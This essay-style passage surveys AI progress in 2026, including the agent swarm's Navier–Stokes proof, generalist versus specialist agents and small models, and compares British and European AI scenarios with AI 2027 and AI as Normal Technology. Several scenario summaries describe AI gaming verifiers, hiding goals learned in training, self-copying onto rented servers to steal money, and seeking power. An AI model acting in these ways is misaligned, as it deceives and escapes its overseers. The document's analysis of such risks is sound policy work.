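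Several systems got full marks in 2026. The first was a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that Huawei also announced a perfect score, and that only seven of the 666 students achieved one. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, then gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot and the mathematics start-up Axiom Math, and all four scored the full 42 points.

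| Year | System | Type | Score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised | 28 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General, with extra mathematical training | 35 |
| 2025 | OpenAI's reasoning model | General | 35 |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | Large language model | 42 |
| 2026 | Axiom Math, in Das's test | Specialised | 42 |
| 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot models, in Das's test | General | 42 |

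Axiom Math's result shows that a specialised system can match general models at this level, but so many systems now get full marks that the contest can no longer show which is better.

Unsolved research problems have no such ceiling. One was to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. Paul Erdős conjectured about 80 years ago that this number can grow only slightly faster than *n*. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding an infinite family of arrangements with many more such pairs. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or for searching through proof strategies.

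### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The most striking result of 2026 came from a large group of general agents and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are used to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time, an event called a singularity, or "blow-up". A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so a singularity would mean that the equations had stopped describing it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

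OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company found a solution. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

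The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group. Two versions of the official problem require a proof that fluids always stay smooth, and two require a proof that they can blow up. Nobody knew which was true, so OpenAI gave the opposing versions to different groups of agents.

OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can blow up even without an outside force. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising prize problem, moved agents to it from the others and showed them the Euler solution. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex to collect the most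 useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 found a proof. It describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, with a core that shrinks as it speeds up. The shrinking keeps the energy finite. For example, if the speed rises tenfold while the core's volume falls a thousandfold, the core's energy falls to a tenth, because energy is proportional to the square of the speed. The proof requires a smooth outside force on the fluid, which the official problem allows in its blow-up versions.

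The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models write. That averages 13 million tokens for each of 10,000 agents, roughly the length of a hundred novels. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

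People chose the problems, divided up the agents and decided when to change direction, but nobody approved the individual steps. Requiring human approval at every step would have made this method impossible, because a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each message would have needed about 310 days without a break to read them all.

### What Lean contributed

Nobody could check the result by reading 130 billion tokens, so OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the finished proof into Lean and verifying it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof.

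Lean is in some ways an ideal tool. It does one job, takes no action in the world and gives the same result whoever wrote the proof. Checking a proof with it also takes far fewer resources than finding one. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can rerun the check, but only organisations that can spend as much as OpenAI could repeat the search.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended. If someone left out the condition that the fluid's energy must stay finite, Lean could accept a valid proof of a much easier theorem. Mathematicians still have to read the statement and its definitions, but these are far shorter than the proof.

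Lean therefore makes it safer to use general agents in mathematics, but it does not replace them. Few other fields have a comparable way to check an agent's work. Reliably checking a drug that a general agent proposes, for example, requires laboratory tests and trials on patients, which take years.

### What a slower route would have missed

A rival effort gives some idea of how mathematics might have progressed without thousands of agents. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had devised about a year earlier. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Anthropic's language models to explore the possibilities. On 15 August 2026 they proved that the Euler equations can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid, and they checked the proof in Lean.

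The two efforts may not have been independent. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge also used Codex extensively, and that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their sessions. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it became public. The company considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from their sessions helped to improve its models, in which case the mathematicians' slower work would account for some of the agents' speed.

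Buckmaster and Alpöge later proved, in November, that a Navier–Stokes fluid can blow up with no outside force, according to the mathematician Terence Tao (November 2026). They again relied heavily on AI. Their proof came 11 weeks after OpenAI's agents found theirs, and it settles a harder version of the question. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had already published its own proof, but it suggests that a rule against large groups of agents might have delayed this kind of result by months rather than decades, provided that mathematicians could still use general models as assistants.

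A rule that allowed only narrow systems would have taken away those assistants too. Specialised provers might still have solved the problem eventually, and Axiom Math's Olympiad score shows that they have improved a lot since 2024. But there is no example yet of a specialised system solving a problem of this importance without help from a general model.

Most people would have lost little from the delay. According to Plus Magazine, the result does not affect the situations in which engineers and forecasters use the equations. People would lose much more by waiting if general agents could make similar progress on diseases, but a mathematical proof is weak evidence that they can.

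### Generalist agents at office work

Researchers have made similar comparisons in software and office work. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) started with OpenHands, an agent designed mainly for programming. They added a search engine, a program for reading files such as PDFs and spreadsheets, and a web browser that lets the model see pages as images. They also told the agent to review its progress and make a new plan every ten steps. They called the result OpenHands-Versa and ran it unchanged on three tests.

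| Test | Best earlier published result | OpenHands-Versa with Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenHands-Versa with Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Multimodal: repairing software with visual elements | 25.3% | 34.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% |
| GAIA: questions that require web research and files | 49.8% | 51.2% | 37.2% | 51.2% |
| The Agent Company: tasks in a simulated software firm | 24.0% | 33.1% | 26.3% | 30.9% |

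OpenHands-Versa beat the best earlier results on all three tests, by 9.1, 1.3 and 9.1 percentage points. The 1.3-point margin, on GAIA, was about four questions out of 300. Soni and colleagues left out of their comparison any systems whose makers had not published enough detail for others to reproduce them, and some of those had scored up to 77 percent on GAIA.

The earlier agents ran on different and mostly older models, so part of the improvement came from Claude. The agents in the last two columns use the same model, which avoids this problem. The generalist is well ahead on web research and somewhat ahead on office tasks, but scores 0.4 points lower on programming. In this case, an agent could become broader without becoming noticeably worse at its original job.

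The specialised agents in this study were also built on general models. Their makers had specialised them by limiting the software they could use, or by writing instructions for one kind of task. The study therefore shows that such limits can hurt performance, but not that a general model beats one trained for a single field. In the market experiment by Qi and colleagues, narrower instructions helped. OpenHands-Versa also relied on narrow tools. Changing its search engine moved its score on a practice set of GAIA questions from 57 to 64 percent, a larger difference than its lead over its best rival.

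### Small models at lower cost

Companies do not always need the best available performance. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), researchers at the chip company Nvidia argue that most of what an AI agent does is repetitive and limited in scope. An agent that handles invoices might have to extract a date, choose which program to call and write the result in a fixed format. A small model trained for those steps could do them all without being able to discuss history or write a poem.

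"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The paper estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can also retrain the smaller model for a new task in a few hours. The paper cites one model with 8 billion parameters that surpassed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling other software.

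The researchers recommend using small models by default and a large one only where a task needs general reasoning. Suppose that a small model costs a twentieth as much per request and handles a share *s* of the requests. Compared with using the large model for everything, the cost is

(1 − *s*) + *s* / 20.

If the small model handles 80 percent of the requests, the cost falls to 24 percent of the original. If it fails on a tenth of those and the large model has to repeat the work, the cost is 32 percent. The company still saves about two-thirds, as long as the failures are detected. An undetected mistake on an invoice could cost far more than the computing.

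*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* also presents the opposing evidence that larger models tend to understand language better than small ones of the same generation, even in specialised tasks. Its case is therefore strongest for simple steps where a small model is already good enough and further improvement would be worth little.

This supports Drexler's vision of many bounded services more than it supports a world without general systems. The remaining 20 percent of requests may include the ones that matter most, such as deciding what to do when a supplier disputes an invoice. Small models are easier to limit to one field, but a set of them can still form an agent that pays the invoice without human approval.

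Small models often learn from large ones too. The Nvidia researchers cite a family of small reasoning models trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and suggest that companies record an agent's requests and use them to train small replacements. Aguirre's proposal counts the computing power that went into a model's training data, so some of these models might not qualify as small under it.

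### The theoretical case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that specialised systems should in principle outperform general ones. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, is one of the four authors. They think people overestimate how general even human intelligence is. For example, Magnus Carlsen is among the best human chess players in history, but ordinary computer programs play much better.

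Their mathematical argument relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best at every possible problem. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of zeros and ones and has to predict the third. If it sees 00, the full sequence could be 000 or 001. Averaged over all eight possible sequences, every prediction rule is right exactly half the time. A program can do better only if it assumes that some sequences are more likely than others.

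The theorem rules out a system that excels at every conceivable task, but people care about only a tiny and unusual selection of tasks. Many of these have a lot in common, so a single system can learn the shared patterns and be good at all of them.

The more practical argument is that resources are limited, so a developer who spends the whole budget on one task should get further than one who divides it among a thousand. Goldfeder and colleagues add that training a model on one task can make it worse at another. They conclude that people should use different AIs for tasks as different as predicting protein structures and folding laundry. AlphaFold is their main example.

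They acknowledge that training on several tasks can also help when the tasks are similar. This seems to have happened in mathematics, where general models overtook AlphaProof in a year. Practice in other subjects may help a model plan a proof, notice a mistake and understand earlier research. But the 2025 Olympiad was not a fair test of their claim, because Google had given Gemini extra mathematical training. Nobody has published a comparison between a specialist and a generalist with equal budgets.

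AlphaFold had a fixed task, a large archive of checked answers and a clear measure of error. Research mathematics has a reliable way to check answers, but each problem may require a different method. The evidence so far fits the view that specialised systems are strongest when the task stays the same, and general ones when nobody can say in advance which knowledge will be useful.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite large models that send each request through only some of their parameters. They see this as specialisation inside a general model, which may accurately describe how the model works. But this makes little difference to someone who wants to limit what AI can do, because users can still ask such a model about proteins, laundry or anything else.

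Their doubts about today's language models have fared less well. LeCun has argued that if each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens contains no error is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

At an error rate of one in 10,000 tokens, a 100,000-token answer would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing no errors. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote more than a million times that many tokens and still found a valid proof. The formula assumes that nobody corrects errors, but agents can test their ideas, discard the bad ones and check each other's work.

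They instead want "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Such a system might produce excellent specialists, but it would also meet part of Google DeepMind's definition of a general system, which includes the ability to learn new skills. Their argument for specialisation therefore does not support keeping AI narrow.

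### Whether developers can make a general model narrow

One way to make a narrow model is to train it on only one subject. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, did this with Mini-Enedina, which analyses how rotating machine shafts bend and wear out. They trained it on 60,000 engineering problems in Portuguese, each with a solution calculated by conventional software. Mini-Enedina has 37.5 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models.

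Mini-Enedina's answers to 6,000 new problems all had the right structure and passed an automatic check of their numbers. Its perplexity was 1.08, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 93 percent, though much of the text was standard code that is easy to predict. It finished its longest answers less reliably, stopping in the right place on only 85 percent of the hardest problems.

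When Leitão Filho and colleagues asked Mini-Enedina about history or literature, it produced repetitive nonsense. They had hoped it would recognise unsuitable questions and decline to answer, but they consider nonsense safer than a convincing mistake because the user notices it at once. However, an engineer who asked a question near the edge of its field, such as one about a flat plate instead of a shaft, might get an answer that looked normal, and the researchers have not solved the problem of detecting such cases.

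The test problems came from the same program as the training problems, and no engineer assessed the answers. The researchers also did not compare Mini-Enedina with a general model trained on the same 60,000 examples, so they could not show that leaving out other subjects had made it better at engineering. Conventional software could already solve every problem in the collection. Mini-Enedina adds the ability to take a request in ordinary language and write the code for the calculation.

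Mini-Enedina shows that a model can be useful without having dangerous abilities in other fields. It never learned to write malicious software, so nobody needs to stop it from doing so.

Removing one ability from a general model is much harder. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data to make the model less useful to criminals. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for the previous Kimi model.

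| | Mini-Enedina | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Train only on one engineering problem | Remove one dangerous subject from broad training |
| Performance in the intended field | All answers passed automatic checks | Remains a capable general model |
| Performance in the unwanted field | Incoherent text | 81% on a hacking test, down from 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the new model still surpassed its predecessor by 48 points, compared with 57.5 without filtering. A likely reason is that hacking depends on ordinary programming skills. Someone who can read unfamiliar code and find its mistakes can repair a program or break into it, and removing descriptions of attacks does not remove this ability.

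On 4 November, Moonshot also published the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone with enough computing power can now train it on the material Moonshot left out. The company could probably have lowered the hacking score much further by also removing programming from the training data, but then the model would have lost one of the main abilities customers want.

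## British and European scenarios that leave AI capability open

A government that trains fewer radiologists today will have fewer of them in the 2030s, whatever AI can do by then. Planners use exploratory scenarios for decisions like this. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes five versions of 2030. They range from one where AI progress slows after 2028 to one where AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work. The Centre for Future Generations' European scenarios include a world where AI stays mostly narrow because developers cannot get any further.

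### Six uncertainties and five futures

GO-Science began by choosing six critical uncertainties, which are factors that would strongly shape the future but whose outcomes are unknown. It scored each from 1 to 5.

| Critical uncertainty | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental tasks |
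| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries control the best AI | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best AI |
| Security | AI often evades control, and misuse is severe | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly but tightly limit its autonomy | AI is everywhere and has wide freedom to act |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers | AI mostly replaces workers |
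| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivals still compete but agree on shared standards |

The scores cover what GO-Science considered plausible by 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than the systems of early 2026.

Six factors with five possible scores each give 15,625 combinations. GO-Science used research, workshops and expert judgement to choose five that seemed coherent and clearly distinct.

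| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.)

AI is equally capable in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios. In Slow Burn, legal worries and public opposition limit what it is allowed to do, and few people lose their jobs. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. Businesses adapt them cheaply and trust them to do more, but criminals adapt them too, and cyberattacks multiply.

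AI is also equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, where it can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, companies let agents finish whole projects, and only half of the replaced workers find new jobs. In Take-Off, AI goes further and automates AI research, and the leading system hides goals it picked up in training.

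Of the British scenarios, Augmented Growth is the closest to tool AI in keeping humans in control, although its AI is general. People stay in charge because of law, custom and a shortage of computing power. GO-Science warns that these barriers may weaken after 2030. Even before then, many workers in the scenario lose mental skills and struggle when the AI fails.

### Testing a policy against the scenarios

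GO-Science recommends three exercises. Officials can work backward from a future they want (backcasting), check how a policy would perform in each scenario (stress testing), and imagine a shock, such as safety checks failing because nobody can test a general system in all its uses.

Suppose a health ministry plans to train a fifth fewer radiologists because it expects AI to read most scans. A stress test might look like this:

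| Scenario | Likely result of training fewer radiologists |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Public opposition deters some hospitals from using AI, so they are short of staff |
| Open Frontier | Hospitals are still cautious, and cyberattacks sometimes disable their software |
| Augmented Growth | AI speeds up the work, but people still review it, so the cut may be too deep |
| Transformation Economy | The cut saves money but leaves hospitals dependent on two American companies |
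| Take-Off | AI reads scans very well, but nobody can verify its aims, so hospitals need staff who can work without it |

The plan works well in one scenario at most. The ministry could instead keep the training places and review the number each year, guided by the share of scans that hospitals already process without a radiologist.

The real Department of Health and Social Care instead took high capability as the starting point for its use of the scenarios, because it thought the important question was how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI. It therefore used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and refined them through interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. This focused its effort on the largest changes but left out the two scenarios in which AI progress slows, so the department could not use the exercise to examine what would happen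 if it relied on AI that never arrived.

### What GO-Science had to revise

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains the first set of scenarios, which officials prepared quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. GO-Science had published an early range of scenarios in October 2023, based on work from that April to September. The team grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five and gave each of the five two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the least plausible, leaving 13, and experts voted to help choose the final five.

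The low end of the capability scale became outdated fastest. In 2023 it described AI that responded only when called on, under human oversight. In the matching scenario, "AI Disappoints", systems in 2030 still struggled with multi-step tasks. AI passed that level about four years early. GO-Science cites METR's finding that the software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from those taking a person four minutes in March 2024 to those taking 12 hours by February 2026.

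| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Main revision |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Even slow progress now produces useful AI |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, with more attention to the benefits of open models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5, because mass job losses require many firms to use AI |
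| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1, and the scenario absorbs "Unpredictable Advanced AI" |
| None | Augmented Growth | Added to balance risks with opportunities |

The new low-end scenario, in which AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself, may also become outdated. Three months after its publication, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, although people chose the problem and redirected the search.

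Reviewers also persuaded GO-Science to separate job losses from adoption, since a technology can spread widely without replacing many people. Augmented Growth, rated 4 for adoption and 2 for displacement, depends on that distinction. The first set had deliberately left out futures that were mostly favourable, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action and the scenarios excluded new action by the UK.

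The revision also removed the only British scenario built around narrow AI. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", shortages of text and data centres push large companies to adapt AI to particular jobs, such as accounting and driving lorries. The systems behave as their operators expect, so the scenario scores 5 for safety. Unemployment and poverty still rise, and people protest. GO-Science concluded that governments should include narrow AI in their plans for economic upheaval. The scenario that replaced this one, "Transformation Economy", has general AI that does the work of remote employees.

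### Striking out combinations

Both organisations used morphological analysis, in which planners list the values each factor could take, form every combination and remove the inconsistent ones. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another, each with a yes or no answer.

One of the nine questions is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether the United States and China have launched huge rival projects to gain a decisive advantage. A third is whether anyone has a reliable way to align AI (make it share its developer's goals) once people can no longer judge its work.

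| AI speeds up research | Rival national projects | Reliable alignment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Strike out: alignment matters less if AI is less capable |
| No | No | Yes | Keep |
| No | Yes | No | Strike out for both reasons |
| No | Yes | Yes | Strike out: governments would have too little reason to race |
| Yes | No | No | Keep |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
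| Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep |

Neither reason holds as a matter of logic. A government might start racing because it expects AI to speed up research later. The first row is also possible, and it resembles the Centre's own Plateau scenario. The Centre seems to have treated alignment as a minor detail in such worlds rather than ruling them out.

The Centre also excluded scenarios in which an American company is at least a year ahead of every competitor but America leads China by less than a year, unless an international agreement coordinated development. This combination is closer to a real contradiction, because a company that far ahead of every competitor is also that far ahead of the Chinese ones.

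Nine yes-or-no factors produce 2⁹, or 512, combinations. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of them, so a single questionable judgement can eliminate 128. The Centre published four exclusions as examples, which together would leave 210 combinations. The team had to make further exclusions and group similar combinations to reach about ten stories.

The remaining example is a hopeful future in which powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. The Centre thought this was plausible but left it out, partly to limit the number of scenarios and partly because misuse was more relevant to policymakers.

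The Centre then revised some of the stories after consulting 20 outside experts, deliberately avoiding anyone with direct ties to the AI industry. In the first draft, an arms race led to acute conflict. After feedback, the Centre added an ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff.

### The five European scenarios

The scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* differ mainly in whether AI research accelerates or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. They also differ in how fast the largest training runs grow before practical limits slow them down.

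| Scenario | Initial yearly growth in training compute | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 times | A Bright Winter: modest AI becomes widely useful | Decentralised Mayhem: open models fuel cyberattacks |
| Big AI | 3 times | The Agent Economy: agents spread, with some European competition | Silicon Blackmail: a few American firms gain power over Europe |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 times | Licensed Utopia: a treaty licenses advanced AI | Unstable Pause: cooperation breaks down |
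| Arms Race | 3.25 times | Hot War: an invasion of Taiwan | Multipolar World: a lasting standoff |
| Take-off | 3.5 times | The Cognitive Revolution: superintelligence without a loss of control | Loss of Control: AI tries to consolidate its power |

The Centre left job losses out of its nine factors because it thought they depended largely on how autonomous AI became. GO-Science's two middle scenarios suggest otherwise. They have the same AI but job displacement scores of 2 and 4, because employers and customers respond differently.

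### A plateau that nobody chose

In the Plateau scenario, developers run short of good text, and artificial text is too expensive and doesn't help enough. They turn to training by trial and error, in which a program called a verifier grades each attempt. A verifier can check a calculation or confirm that an online order is correct. But each field needs its own verifier, and the AI often learns to trick it without mastering the task.

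General agents remain slow and expensive, and lose track during long tasks. Specialised agents do better. Accountants use them every day to reconcile financial statements, and game developers supervise several coding agents at once. By late 2026, progress has slowed further and companies concentrate on smaller models that run on phones and laptops, which communities adapt to their own languages. The largest models in this scenario use well over 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's proposed cap, but do not become dependable general agents.

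In A Bright Winter, a fictional company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt at a better agent in 2027, with five times more computing power than any public model has used. The new agent is only slightly better. AI shares crash and many start-ups close, but the useful products survive. Doctors learn to cross-check AI diagnoses, and scheduling assistants have fixed rules against double-booking. By 2029 many people see AI as just another tool. This outcome resembles the Foresight Institute's hopeful 2035, but it comes about without anyone agreeing to limits on AI.

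In Decentralised Mayhem, the attempt succeeds. A rival soon publishes a similar model with protections against malicious retraining, but a research group breaks them in December 2027. Hackers use altered copies to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China eventually ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but they cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

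The Centre says there is "no business-as-usual scenario", because even existing AI would change work and culture if widely used. Organisations take years to adopt a technology, so its effects can keep growing after it stops improving. The Centre also thinks many people underestimate how strongly society may resist AI.

A Bright Winter supports this only in part. It includes addictive AI companions, and later a market crash and more cybercrime, but the slow pace gives most people time to adapt. Decentralised Mayhem is weaker support because its upheaval follows a breakthrough in general agents, so the plateau has partly ended. GO-Science's 2023 story about narrow automation is stronger support, since a system that can only drive lorries can still put lorry drivers out of work. These scenarios are invented, however, so their agreement is not evidence of how likely such disruption is.

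Technical limits also protect less than an agreed rule, because a single discovery can end them without warning. GO-Science makes a similar point about Slow Burn, where a sudden breakthrough could surprise institutions used to gradual change.

The Centre finished its scenarios in April 2025, and the Plateau scenario's dates have proved wrong, since agents were still improving quickly in late 2026. A plateau could still come, but it would begin with far more capable general agents than the scenario assumed.

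### Missing worlds, missing probabilities and missing policies

GO-Science's five scenarios cannot represent all 15,625 combinations. GO-Science admits that they generally assume more capable AI will lead to more adoption, although law or culture could prevent this. None combines very high capability with low adoption, so the set leaves out the world many supporters of tool AI want, in which people could build powerful general agents but choose to restrict them. GO-Science kept the set small and broad so that officials would use it, and encourages departments to write their own versions. The Centre for Future Generations likewise did not want to overwhelm its readers.

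Neither organisation says how likely each scenario is. GO-Science argues that gathering more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, in which even the range of outcomes is unknown. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but left them out because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it.

Officials with limited budgets still need some idea of how likely each scenario is. Suppose a backup system for hospitals costs £10 million and would save £200 million in Take-Off but nothing in the other scenarios. It is worth buying if the probability of Take-Off is above 10 / 200, or 5 percent. The scenarios help officials estimate the loss, but not decide whether the probability is 2 or 20 percent. People make such judgements anyway. The health department in effect treated the low-capability scenarios as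 too unlikely to matter when it set them aside, and the Centre itself calls futures without disruption "unlikely".

GO-Science also treats AI capability as largely outside the UK's control. It leaves new British policies out of its scenarios so that officials can add one and see what difference it makes. The 2023 edition concedes that it is "implausible" that the government would do nothing until 2030, but warns against overstating what any one government can achieve. Treating capability as external is a reasonable simplification for Britain, which has little control over how fast American and Chinese companies improve their models. It would make less sense for the United States, where the government can restrict chips or training runs.

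In the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, policy can change AI capability, because an international agreement to limit advanced AI is one of the nine factors. In Diplomacy, an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and steals money, and the public alarm leads governments to cooperate. In one ending, they agree on a capability limit that they review every year. The scenario shows how a treaty might come about and what it might do. To decide whether to sign one, however, a government would need to compare this ending with one in which only the treaty failed. In the Centre's other ending, alignment research goes badly too.

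## AI as Normal Technology and AI 2027: choosing a policy when forecasts conflict

GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations both declined to say which of their futures was most likely. In April 2025, two other groups published conflicting forecasts. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and becomes superintelligent soon afterwards. Two weeks later, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change society over decades, while people stayed in control of it as they have with electricity and the internet. A government has to decide what to allow before it knows which group is right.

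### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. More capable AI does little to speed up the last two stages. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

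"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that people overestimate how fast AI is spreading because they count access instead of use. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Both figures predate the agents of 2026. Use of thinking models rose sharply once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, so a product change can quickly remove some barriers to use.

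Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool, meaning only that people can and should control it. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* notes that Narayanan does expect general AI, but later than most people think and only after AI has been used in the real world for a long time.

*AI as Normal Technology* bases its confidence about control on limits outside the AI. A program that rewrites its own code still doesn't have the password to a bank's payment system, and the bank can require two employees to approve a large transfer. The paper concludes that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The argument assumes that companies keep such limits in place, but Codex already judges for itself which of its decisions need a person's approval.

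### Why AI 2027 expects a sudden one

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, summarises its plot in *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up again. AI passes human level around mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

The story allows for bottlenecks. A fictional company, OpenBrain, runs about 200,000 copies of its best model at 30 times the speed of human thought. Four copies together do the work of one superhuman programmer, so OpenBrain has about 50,000 of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this enormous workforce would make algorithms improve only four times as fast. By their account, about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If computing power keeps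 growing at its old rate, total progress speeds up by a factor of

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5,

which they treat as roughly a doubling. Larger gains come when AI also becomes better than people at choosing which experiments to run, a skill researchers call taste. A team with good taste still has to wait for its experiments to finish, but it wastes fewer of them.

In AI 2027, China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and OpenBrain cannot rule out that its models only appear to follow the rules it gave them. The story then splits into two endings, one of them written to reach a good outcome from a difficult position.

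*AI 2027* shows roughly the single course of events its authors thought most likely, but the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving ranged from 2028 to 2035. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, and every other year less, can call 2027 the most likely year and still expect AGI to come later.

The two groups disagree most about whether more intelligent AI could overcome bottlenecks outside the technology itself. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team replied that AI would begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and would then be able to do what Narayanan and Kapoor say it cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better technical design cannot remove an obstacle that isn't technical, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

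### Resilience or a pause

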